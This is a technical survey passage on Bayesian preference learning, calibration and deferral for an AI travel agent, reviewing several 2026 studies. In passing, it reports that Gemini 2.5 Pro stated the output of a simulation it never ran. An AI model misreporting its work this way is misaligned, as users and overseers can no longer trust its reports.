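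In one example with seven drinks, a complete set of comparisons would take 21 judgements. ALEC started from six and needed two more to identify water as the favourite, with an estimated chance of error of at most 5%. In simulations with 15 options, the share of runs that found the best one was as follows:

| Noise | Random pairs, 30 comparisons | Pairs chosen for overall accuracy, 30 | ALEC, 30 | ALEC, 45 | All 105 |
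|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 78% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Medium | 61% | 61% | 68% | 75% | 76% |
| High | 44% | 48% | 56% | 65% | 68% |

ALEC's 45 comparisons worked almost as well as the full set of 105. The design that aimed to estimate every option accurately did no better than random pairs at medium noise, because it used comparisons on options that were never going to win. Ranking again after each answer helped mainly with larger sets of options and made almost no difference with seven. An updated version of a rule from the 1980s matched ALEC in most settings.

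Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also let the method stop early, once it estimated at most a 10% chance that its pick was more than 5% worse than the best option. This saved 11% to 36% of the optional comparisons. When the method stopped for this reason, its pick was actually more than 5% worse in at most 9.5% of runs. That figure rose to almost 18% in the noisiest simulations when the method started with a more optimistic assumption about the noise.

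These results all come from simulated users who report how many times better one option is than another. A plain choice between two flights contains less information, so a travel agent would need more comparisons. The lesson for the travel agent is to ask its few questions about the leading flights.

### Two choices against a written instruction

An agent could skip the comparisons and ask users to describe their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches. They analysed results from 267 adults recruited online in the United States. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and finally made 13 new choices. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices, either from the 13 earlier ones or from the instructions.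 Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

The model correctly predicted 74% of a person's new choices from their earlier ones, 71% from their written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. When Ellis and Huang gave the model fewer earlier choices, two were enough to match the accuracy it got from the instructions, but only if they came from the right kind of question.

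Some of the questions were easy, with one lottery plainly better than the other. Others were hard, with little difference in average payout. A third group tested for known departures from standard theory, such as a change of preference when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Two choices from the hard or third group worked as well as the instructions, while two easy ones brought the model to only 68%. Nearly everyone gives the same answer to an easy question, so the answer reveals little about the person and the information gain is low.

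The instructions did worse largely because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, accuracy was 73%. Choices also had the greatest advantage over instructions for people whose decisions departed most often from standard theory, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words.

Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People could not reliably tell which worked better for them. When asked which of the two agents should act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is not clearly different from guessing.

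The experiment probably favours choices more than ordinary life would. Most of the new easy and hard questions were slight variations on the old ones, so a model that saw all 13 choices could often reuse an earlier answer. Lotteries also have no hidden context. A traveller can write "I have to be home by six on Friday", but a few past bookings wouldn't reveal that. An agent that can get both choices and written statements has good reason to use both.

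The 65% result also shows how much a prior can help. A coin flip would get 50%, so the model's prior about how people choose added 15 percentage points, and thirteen of the person's own choices added another nine.

### Learning a prior from other users

In the worked example, the agent began with a flat prior, which gave all four values of an hour the same probability. Suppose it has served thousands of other travellers and found that 45% value an hour at £30, another 45% at £50, and 5% each at £10 and £70. If it uses these shares as its prior for a new customer, the standard deviation starts at £13 instead of £22. Even ten bookings would not have narrowed the flat prior that far. A language model could also write such a prior from general knowledge about travellers, without any customer records.

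Real preferences have more than one dimension, so an agent needs a compact way to describe how people differ. Reward factorisation assumes that everyone's utility is a mixture of the same few components:

u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)

This resembles the linear utility with a weight for each feature, except that the model learns the functions φ from many users' choices. One function might score flights as a hurried business traveller would, and another as a bargain hunter would. The agent only has to learn the new user's mixture of these functions, which takes fewer choices than learning every preference from scratch.

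Earlier versions gave each user a point estimate of these weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give each user a distribution instead. A neural network turns each of the user's choices into a bell curve over a shared space of preferences, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The method then combines the curves:

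1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² · Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

More precise evidence gets more weight, and the variance falls as examples accumulate. The components are also bell curves, in the same space as the user's curve, and those closest to it get the most weight. When the components disagree about a pair, the method moves its prediction towards 50%.

Lee and colleagues tested this on preferences between texts. For simulated users with very diverse tastes, the method predicted 95.1% of the choices of users not seen in training, compared with 90.5% for a model that treated everyone alike. The gain was much smaller on PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences between chatbot answers (61.6% against 60.2%). The method beat its rivals with one to nine examples per user, and its lead over the next best was largest with only one, when a prior should help most. In most tests, its probabilities were also better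 calibrated than those of the model that treated everyone alike, but Lee and colleagues did not compare calibration with the other personalised methods.

The method's measure of uncertainty doesn't distinguish between having too few examples from a person and the person having varied tastes. Lee and colleagues describe one person with three consistent examples and another with ten varied ones, and the method treats both as uncertain. Asking more questions would help with the first person, but the second may like several styles, and more questions wouldn't change that.

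### Training on simulated users

Another way to build a prior is to train a model to adapt to new people. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, show a language model several choices by one user and train it to favour the answer to a new question that the same user would prefer. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new user from the choices in its input without further training, an ability called in-context learning. Since each choice gives at most one bit, four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and eight at most 256.

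Few datasets contain many choices from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preferences by having language models play invented characters. A vaguely described character might prefer vegan recipes in one answer and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had a model add details to each description until the choices became consistent. This reduced the average uncertainty about a character's choice from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, to 0.13.

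The trained model also learned to write a description of the user before answering. Its answers then won 90.3% of comparisons with the original model's, judged on behalf of 1,500 simulated users. The original model won 90.9% when it was given the simulated user's true description, so the choices had conveyed almost everything useful. In a study with 50 real people, who each judged 11 questions, a version of the model won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with another baseline. Real people's preferences seem harder to infer than simulated users', but real people still preferred the model's answers more often than not. The study measured which answers people liked, and the method doesn't separately estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which an agent would need to decide when to defer.

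A model can also learn from simulated users which questions to ask. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on utility functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes. At each step, the network proposes a pair and is told which option the simulated user prefers. Training rewards the network for the value of the best option found so far, summed over the whole series of questions. The network can therefore learn to ask a question that helps only several steps later, which a rule based on the next decision alone can't do.

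Zhang and colleagues compared the network with five rules that use Gaussian processes. One, qEUBO, picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. On artificial test functions, the network usually found the best or second-best option among the methods and was about twelve times as fast as the quickest rival. It came second on data about candy preferences and third on data about sushi preferences, although the results varied a lot between runs. Both datasets pool many people's tastes into one, so these results don't measure how well the network learns one person's tastes.

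Speed matters less for the travel agent because it can quickly check all 190 pairs among twenty flights. The network also has to be retrained whenever the number of features changes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly on preferences unlike those in its training data.

### When the user is unlike the others

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) examine that last problem in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They prove that a transformer with a single layer of linear attention can keep mispredicting an unfamiliar user even after seeing unlimited choices. This network averages the user's choices and then converts the average into utilities with a fixed linear rule.

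The average levels off as preferences get stronger, so the network can underestimate a strong preference. Suppose the training users all have mild preferences, so that an hour saved and a later departure are each worth about one unit, where a unit is the noise scale. These users pick the better flight 73% of the time, and the network learns a conversion that turns this 73% into one unit. A new user values an hour saved the same way, but values avoiding an early start at five units. This user avoids early flights 99.3% of the time, but the same conversion turns that into only 2.1 units. The agent then books a 6 a.m. flight because it saves three hours, although the user would want to save at least five hours to accept the early start.

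Bradley–Terry choice probabilities contain the information needed to adapt to new people, but Sun and colleagues' proof shows that this network fails to extract it. The proof doesn't support their broader conclusion that binary choices are fundamentally insufficient for this. Larger networks may have the same weakness. In a simulation, GPT-2, an older language model, correctly predicted 93% of choices for users like those in its training data but only 69% for a different kind of user.

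Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard model of decision-making, a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. With the scale that Sun and colleagues use,

utility difference = (average choice) / (2 × average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The ratio keeps growing after the choices themselves have become almost unanimous. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for the unfamiliar users rose to 88%, while its accuracy for familiar ones fell slightly, to 91%.

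They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Using response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63% to 71% after 16 choices, but only from 58% to 61% after four. The formula needs averages, and in this test the researchers grouped several participants as one new type of user. A travel agent has only a few clicks from one person, and a slow click may only mean that the person was interrupted.

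Pooling other people's choices can even give worse predictions than ignoring differences between users. In a simulated test by Lee and colleagues with very diverse tastes, PReF, a rival method that uses shared components and point estimates, correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new users, below the 90.5% of the model that treated everyone alike. Shared components also limit which tastes a model can represent. If every component scores short layovers higher than long ones, no mixture of them can describe someone who likes a long layover.

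A strong prior affects the agent's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose an hour is worth £70 to the new customer, who first pays £60 and then £120 to save two hours. With the flat prior, the agent gives £70 a probability of 59%. With the prior from other travellers, it gives £70 only 14% and gives £50 a probability of 64%. It is then further from the truth but more confident, with a standard deviation of £12 instead of £15. If the customer keeps getting similar offers, it will typically take about 23 bookings for the evidence to outweigh the prior's nine-to-one odds in favour of £50 over £70, which is nearly six years at four flights a year. If the prior had given £70 zero probability, the agent could not have learned the true value from any number of bookings.

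The strong prior also makes the agent less likely to ask the question that would correct it. Before the £240 flight, an agent with the flat prior would expect a noiseless answer to the £60 question to improve the booking by £23. With the prior from other travellers, it would expect an improvement of less than £6, so if interrupting the customer costs £10, it will buy the wrong ticket without asking.

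## Can language models infer a user's preferences from choices?

As Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment showed, a language model starts with a rough prior about how people choose. To act for a particular user, it also has to update that prior as the user makes choices. Models from 2024 hardly did this. Newer models that reason before answering do it much better, but an agent can also leave the updating to an explicit preference learner, a separate program that applies Bayes' rule.

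### Five rounds of flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) tests language models on a task much like the travel agent's. In each of five rounds, the model gets three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It is then told which flight a simulated user chose. The user's preferences are four hidden weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0. The user always picks the flight with the highest utility, so the choices contain no noise.

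A program called the Bayesian assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly because there are only 624 possible users. It starts by giving them all the same probability, then rules out those who would have chosen differently from the actual user. Suppose price and duration are both scaled from 0 to 1, and the user prefers a cheap, slow flight (0.2 and 0.9) to a more expensive, faster one (0.6 and 0.3). A user with weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration would make this choice, because the slow flight has a utility of −0.65 and the faster one −0.75. The assistant can eliminate a user with the two weights swapped, who would choose the faster flight.

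After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. A random guess would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 37% |
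| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Even the Bayesian assistant could not identify every user. A choice among three flights gives at most 1.6 bits of information, so five choices give at most 7.9 bits, but singling out one of 624 users takes 9.3. The best language model was 23 percentage points behind the Bayesian assistant, and most models had barely improved since the first round. Giving the models 30 rounds, describing the flights in plain numbers or prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, their summary for Google Research, that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

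These older models date from 2024, except GPT-4.1 Mini, which dates from 2025. None belongs to the later generation trained to reason at length before answering.

### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained the smallest model from each of the three open families on ten simulated conversations with each possible user. In one version, oracle teaching, the assistant in these conversations always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

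Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses (Bayesian teaching), including the wrong ones, worked better than training on the correct answers (oracle teaching). After five rounds, Gemma reached 61% with oracle teaching and 76% with Bayesian teaching. Llama reached 62% and 75%, and Qwen 53% and 68%. A likely reason is that the correct flight in the first round depends on preference weights the model has no information about, so oracle teaching trains it to give answers it could not have inferred. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the choices so far, which are also in the model's input.

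The training also helped on other tasks. On a hotel task with new features, such as distance from the centre, the models trained with Bayesian teaching reached 59% to 66%, compared with 36% to 41% before training. On a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to build, they reached 69% to 73%, up from 43% to 59%. Training directly on the shopping task worked better, but a developer may not have the data to do that.

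In a further test, 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights in five rounds. The trained models improved from round to round. The untrained models didn't learn anything about the individual user, but they did well from the start, probably because most people want similar things, such as low prices. Every assistant did worse with real people than with simulated users because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

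With these real users, the models trained with Bayesian teaching were more accurate than the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues see this as evidence that language models handle noise better. However, their Bayesian assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so one careless choice can rule out the user's true weights. A learner that assumed Bradley–Terry noise would have been a fairer comparison, because a careless choice would only lower the probability of those weights.

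### Beliefs or only better recommendations?

Van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Good recommendations are weak evidence for this, since an agent with the wrong beliefs about a user can still pick the right flight. An agent that has to decide when to defer also needs accurate beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for beliefs about the user inside the trained models, focusing on the smaller Gemma 2.

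The model with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the one with oracle teaching 69%. Shuffling the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. The model with Bayesian teaching also tended to be uncertain when the assistant was (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for oracle teaching).

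Next, they trained a probe, a simple formula for estimating the assistant's posterior from a model's internal activations. The probe worked on both trained models, but better on the one trained with Bayesian teaching. It recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers added to the model a blend of activations typical of a particular preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights. They then measured whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have changed, and stayed the same otherwise. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77%. The model with oracle teaching scored 52%, about chance, so it hardly used the partly correct beliefs it had.

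Finally, they gave the beliefs that the probe read to a program that calculated the expected utility of each flight. For the model with oracle teaching, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 69% to 78%. For the model with Bayesian teaching, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so that model was already using its beliefs almost as well as the program could. Its remaining mistakes seem to come mostly from errors in those beliefs.

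Bayesian teaching therefore improved the recommendations and also produced beliefs about the user in the model, although these were imperfect. The beliefs were also hard to access. Changing the activations at a single point had no effect, so the researchers had to change them across eight layers and dozens of words. An AI travel agent could hardly rely on this method to measure its uncertainty about a user.

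### Writing the beliefs down

A simpler way to see a model's beliefs is to have it write them out. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, to do this using conversations from an explicit Bayesian agent. The agent chose its questions by expected information gain.

In one task, an agent recommends films to a simulated user with hidden weights on eight attributes. The agent asks ten questions, each comparing two films the user has seen, and then recommends one of 40 others. Before training, the model found the user's favourite among the 40 in 3% of cases. After training on only the Bayesian agent's questions and recommendations, it did so in 8.5%. When the training also included the Bayesian agent's estimates of the weights and of each film's utility, the figure was 34.5%, not far below the Bayesian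 agent's own 41%.

The model trained without beliefs asked fairly good questions. It did hardly any better when Li and colleagues gave it the Bayesian agent's questions instead. They recovered much of the missing accuracy by applying an exact calculation to the model's own questions and the user's answers. The model had collected useful information but could not turn it into a recommendation without writing out the intermediate steps.

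This skill didn't carry over to new kinds of task. The researchers had three tasks, which also included decoding logic circuits and guessing words. Models trained on two of them did no better on the third than before training. Qiu and colleagues found more transfer, but all of their tasks involved inferring a user's tastes from choices.

A bigger problem for deferring is that the written belief about films contains only the posterior mean of each weight, not its uncertainty. The explicit agent has the full distribution and also made better recommendations. A version with more accurate inference found the favourite film in 56% of cases.

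### A prior from the model, updates from a program

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. Before the user has made any choices, the model receives a description of the task and, optionally, of the person, and estimates a few quantities, such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour. A program converts these estimates into a prior, which a conventional Bayesian learner updates with each choice. The learner uses multinomial logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to three or more options.

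The questions are about money because utilities have no natural unit. Suppose the model estimates that an hour is worth £40 to the user, and the flights on offer have a standard deviation of £60 in price and two hours in duration. The method counts a £60 price difference as one unit of utility, so two hours, worth £80, count as 1.33 units. It then puts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around each weight. If the weight on price were known, the prior for the value of an hour would have a mean of £40 and a standard deviation of £30, which is wide enough for a few bookings to change the estimate.

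Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of human choices, with 100 people from each. The table shows the accuracy of predictions made before the learner had seen any of a person's choices. The uninformed prior has the same spread but is centred on zero. In direct prediction, the same language model predicts the choices itself.

| Choices between | Uninformed prior | Agentic-Priors | Direct prediction | Prior fitted to other people's choices |
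|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss trains and cars | 26% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| Ways to travel in London | 22% | 62% | 44% | 78% |
| Cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 48% | 64% |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 42% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car | 49% | 54% | 49% | 66% |
| Beers | 35% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 56% | 75% |

The gains over the uninformed prior range from 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest, for the Swiss and London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing. The gains also shrink quickly. On three datasets, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice. By log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people, so it mainly helps the first users of a new product.

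Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than of the user. On four of the seven datasets, accuracy was higher when the model was given no information about the user. A travel agent can probably get a reasonable starting estimate of how much customers value an hour this way, but age and income probably won't reveal much about how a particular customer differs from the rest.

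Direct prediction was never significantly better than the combined method, and was up to 18 points less accurate. On four datasets it fell further behind as the model received more of the person's choices. The experiments used Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, so they provide little evidence about models that can reason through the update.

The language model also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range, they had to widen the range about 16-fold before the learner adapted as fast as it did with the fixed spread. For example, a range of £38 to £42 an hour would become £8 to £72. A prior based on how much the model's answers varied when it was asked eight times was also too narrow. The method therefore uses the model's answers only to set the centre of the prior.

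### When the model doesn't follow the statistics

An agent can also combine the two parts in the opposite order, so that the learner estimates the preferences and the language model makes the final choice. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) tested this in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* with simulated users who prefer different apps for the same job, such as ordering a coffee. For each request, the agent chooses among six suitable apps and finds out whether it picked the one the user wanted. A statistical learner tracks each user's habits over 500 requests.

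In one design, the language model received the learned preferences as percentages and chose the app. In the other, the learner chose the app, and the language model only checked whether the user had asked for a particular one by name. With GPT-5.2 and users who always wanted the same app for each kind of request, the first design picked the right app 53% of the time and the second 87%. With users whose choices varied, the figures were 35% and 47%.

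Gan and colleagues examined the difference further with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. When the user had not named an app, the model picked something other than the learner's top choice on 61% to 87% of requests, depending on how the prompt presented the statistics. It was right on 12% to 17% of those requests, compared with 41% to 46% when it followed the learner. Even with a prompt instructing it to pick the highest percentage, "no exceptions", it picked something else on 69% of requests where the user had not named an app.

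They attribute this to an "irreducible execution noise" in language models. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured these departures in only one mid-sized model, which they had set to answer without random variation. The model may have been judging which app's name best fitted the request. Still, the finding illustrates the problem Lin and colleagues describe, in which the part of an agent that acts fails to use a useful signal.

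The language model did much better in another test, where every ordinary request described something that only one of the six apps could do, without naming the app. On its own, the model chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the design in which the learner chose. Showing the model the preference percentages lowered its accuracy to 77%. The language model became more accurate than the learner's design when somewhere between a third and two thirds of requests contained such clues.

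### One model or two parts?

The poor results of models from 2024 are no longer a good argument for a separate learner. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models on identifying invented proteins from experimental results. The models received the prior and the relevant probabilities and had to calculate the posterior. Models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 came very close to the exact answer when they used reasoning, but were far off without it. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and identified the proteins as successfully as the exact method.

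A travel agent's problem is less well defined. Nobody tells the agent which features matter to the user or how noisy the user's choices are, so its calculations can be correct but based on the wrong choice model. Better reasoning also helps models interpret information more than it helps them gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), extended reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, and that lost to poor information gathering by only 3.0 points.

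A separate record of the agent's beliefs would also help keep its estimates consistent between conversations. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini's answers were contradictory in 10% of cases and Gemma 4's in one case out of 30. A traveller's bookings may be months apart, so an agent that estimates the value of an hour anew for each one could give a different answer without any new evidence. Filbry and colleagues doubt that the updating still needs strict external control, but they recommend storing the beliefs explicitly.

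An explicit learner works best when a few known features explain most choices and the user's tastes are stable. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested one on choosing which language model should answer each user's prompts. For 200 simulated users, a short history of pairwise choices gave most of the benefit of knowing their tastes. This was an easy case because the simulated users followed the same logit model that the learner assumed. An explicit learner also provides a posterior, which the agent can use to calculate the value of deferring. It is a particularly good choice if the language model is small or has to answer without reasoning.

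A language model without a separate preference learner is better suited to products whose important features are hard to list in advance, and to requests in which users already state what they want. If the model can reason and run code, it can also build its own preference learner, which makes the two designs less distinct. None of these studies compared the designs on real people's choices using a model that could do both, so it is unclear how much a separate learner would still help.

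Even without such a comparison, some evidence supports dividing the work between a language model and a program. Qiu and colleagues had their models rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then used a program to choose the flight from these ratings. This was generally more accurate than having the models recommend a flight directly. In a travel agent, the language model could suggest the prior and turn each flight into features, while a program updates the value of an hour and compares the tickets. If the user mentions a friend who lives near the layover, the language model can exclude that booking from the update. Otherwise the program would treat the longer journey as evidence that the user values time less.

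## What makes the model's uncertainty calibrated, and how is that tested?

A posterior over a user's utilities gives probabilities for the user's next choice, such as a 69% chance of taking the direct flight. It also gives intervals for utility differences, such as a 90% chance that the direct flight is between £41 worse and £91 better for this user than the connecting one. Most published tests check the choice probabilities. An agent deciding when to defer depends on the intervals, which can be badly wrong even when every choice probability is right.

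### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose two travel agents use Thurstone's model, and both estimate that the direct flight is £25 better for the user. The cautious agent attaches a standard deviation of £40 to this estimate and assumes choice noise of £30. The confident agent attaches only £14 to the estimate and assumes noise of £48. Each agent combines its two figures, as in Chu and Ghahramani's formula, to predict a choice:

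cautious agent: Φ( 25 / √(40² + 30²) ) = Φ(25/50) = 69%

confident agent: Φ( 25 / √(14² + 48²) ) = Φ(25/50) = 69%

Suppose that many users look the same to the agents as this one, and that the cautious agent's figures are right for them. About 69% of these users take the direct flight, so both agents' choice probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the agents' intervals are very different.

| | Cautious agent | Confident agent |
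|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for the utility difference | −£41 to £91 | £2 to £48 |
| Users whose true difference lies inside it | 90% | 44% |
| Stated chance that the direct flight is worse | 27% | 4% |
| Expected gain if the user picks the better flight | £6.50 | £0.21 |

An agent gains from deferring only if it would otherwise have booked the wrong flight, and the size of the gain is the difference in the flights' value to the user. Both depend on how uncertain the agent is about that difference. The choice probability mixes this uncertainty with noise, so the agent can't use it to work out the value of deferring. If an interruption costs the user £2, the confident agent books the direct flight without asking, and 27% of these users get the worse flight.

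Finding out which agent is right takes at least two choices from each user. If a pair of flights has an estimated difference of zero and the other figures stay the same, both agents predict a 50% chance of either choice. If a user faces such a choice twice, the cautious agent predicts a 72% chance that the answers will match, because a user who really prefers direct flights will tend to pick them again. The confident agent treats the answers as mostly noise and predicts only a 52% chance of a match. A test of the intervals therefore needs several choices from each person and has to score the agent's predictions for those choices together.

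### Three measures

Expected calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose an agent predicts whether each of 100 users will take the direct flight. It gives 50 of them a 60% chance, and 27 (54%) take it. It gives the other 50 a 90% chance, and 40 (80%) take it.

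expected calibration error = 0.5 × |0.54 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.08

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the user took the flight and 0 if not.

Brier score = (27 × 0.4² + 23 × 0.6² + 40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.211

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank agents differently. Since 67 of the 100 users took the direct flight, an agent that gave everyone a 67% chance would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.221, worse than the first agent's, because it does not distinguish likely buyers from unlikely ones. A tester needs both measures, because an agent that does distinguish them can get a good Brier score despite poor calibration. The first agent's Brier score would have improved by only 0.007 if it had stated the correct 54% and 80%.

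Interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true utility difference. For 90% intervals it should be 90%, but the confident agent's was 44%. Coverage doesn't measure width, so an agent could capture every true difference by giving intervals from minus a million pounds to plus a million. The tester should therefore report the average width too.

Coverage is also hard to measure with real people, because the tester can't observe their utilities, which are known in a simulation. The tester needs a substitute, such as the amounts people say they would pay or an estimate from a much longer record of their choices.

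*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure the uncertainty of reward models, converts the intervals for utilities into upper and lower bounds on the choice probability. It then groups similar bounds and counts an error only when the observed share of choices falls outside them. This catches some intervals that are too narrow, but it doesn't test coverage. The confident agent's interval of £2 to £48 gives bounds of 52% and 84%. The observed share is 69%, so the agent has no error on this measure, even though its interval misses the true difference for more than half of the users. The measure also can't detect intervals that are too wide, since bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass.

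### Calibrated on average

Bayes' rule guarantees calibrated uncertainty if users' utilities are distributed as the prior assumes, users choose as the choice model assumes, and the agent computes the posterior exactly. A user's true utilities are then, in effect, a random draw from the posterior, so 90% intervals contain them 90% of the time. Calibration can fail if any of these conditions isn't met, for example when the agent uses the Laplace approximation instead of computing the posterior exactly. A developer can test the calculation separately by drawing artificial users from the agent's own prior, but testing the prior and the choice model requires real users' choices.

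The guarantee holds on average over users, so the agent can still be nearly always wrong for some group of them. Suppose it starts with the earlier prior from other travellers (45% each at £30 and £50 an hour, 5% each at £10 and £70), with the same noise and the same offers of a two-hour saving for £60 and then £120. After these two bookings, the agent lists the fewest values that together have a probability of at least 80%. Whatever the customer chose, the list is £30 and £50. This list contains the true value for 90% of customers, which is above the 80% target, but never for the 10% who value an hour at £10 or £70.

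Pooling choice probabilities across users can also hide poor calibration for a minority. Suppose an agent gives every user an 80% chance of making the choice it predicts. If 90% of users make that choice 84% of the time and the other 10% make it 44% of the time, the overall rate is 80%. The pooled calibration error is then zero, but the error for the minority is 36 percentage points.

Testing each user separately would solve this, but one user makes too few choices. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance to each of ten predictions about one person. A perfectly calibrated agent will get seven or fewer right in 32% of such tests, and an overconfident agent that is right only 60% of the time will get eight or more right in 17%. To estimate the agent's accuracy to within five percentage points, the tester would need about 250 such predictions. At four flights a year, collecting them would take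 more than 60 years, and the user's tastes would have changed long before then.

Small samples also inflate the measured calibration error. If each bin holds ten predictions of 50%, even a perfectly calibrated agent will have an average error of about 0.12.

Calibration tests have to pool predictions across users, but testers can at least do this within groups, such as business travellers, people with children or customers with fewer than three bookings, and report the worst group's result alongside the average. This requires a record of who belongs to each group and hundreds of predictions per group. It can still miss poor calibration for people with unusual tastes, because they may have nothing else in common by which to group them.

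### Getting uncertainty out of larger models

For a travel agent with a few known features, Bayes' rule gives the posterior directly. Models that judge text or robot movements usually compute utilities with a neural network that may have millions or billions of parameters. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model uses the single setting of those parameters that makes the observed choices most probable, and it gives each option one score. The logistic formula turns two scores into a probability, but that probability reflects only choice noise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model provides no information about its own uncertainty.

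They also blame the training data for poor calibration, because someone who prefers an answer with 51% confidence produces the same label as someone who prefers it with 99% confidence. They recommend graded labels, which an AI judge could supply, and training on the Brier score. The graded labels probably matter more than the choice of score, because the usual training loss also rewards correct probabilities.

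The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and treats the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. This method is easy to understand, but training many networks takes a lot of compute, so ensembles tend to be small, and a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five networks, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. The networks can also share a mistake, in which case their scores agree and the estimated uncertainty is too low.

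Ensembles have another problem that is specific to preferences. Adding a constant to every utility changes no choice, so one network can score two flights at 10 and 8 while another scores them at 110 and 108, and both fit the data equally well. The difference between the flights is the same in both networks, but each flight's scores are 100 apart. *RewardUQ* handles this by penalising scores that drift away from zero during training. Measuring the spread of the differences across networks instead would avoid the problem.

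A Bayesian last layer needs only one large network. The network turns each option into a list of numbers z, and the utility is a weighted sum of these numbers, as in the linear model with a weight for each feature. The developer keeps the network fixed and computes an approximate posterior for the final weights. The standard deviation of an option's utility is then

u(x) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

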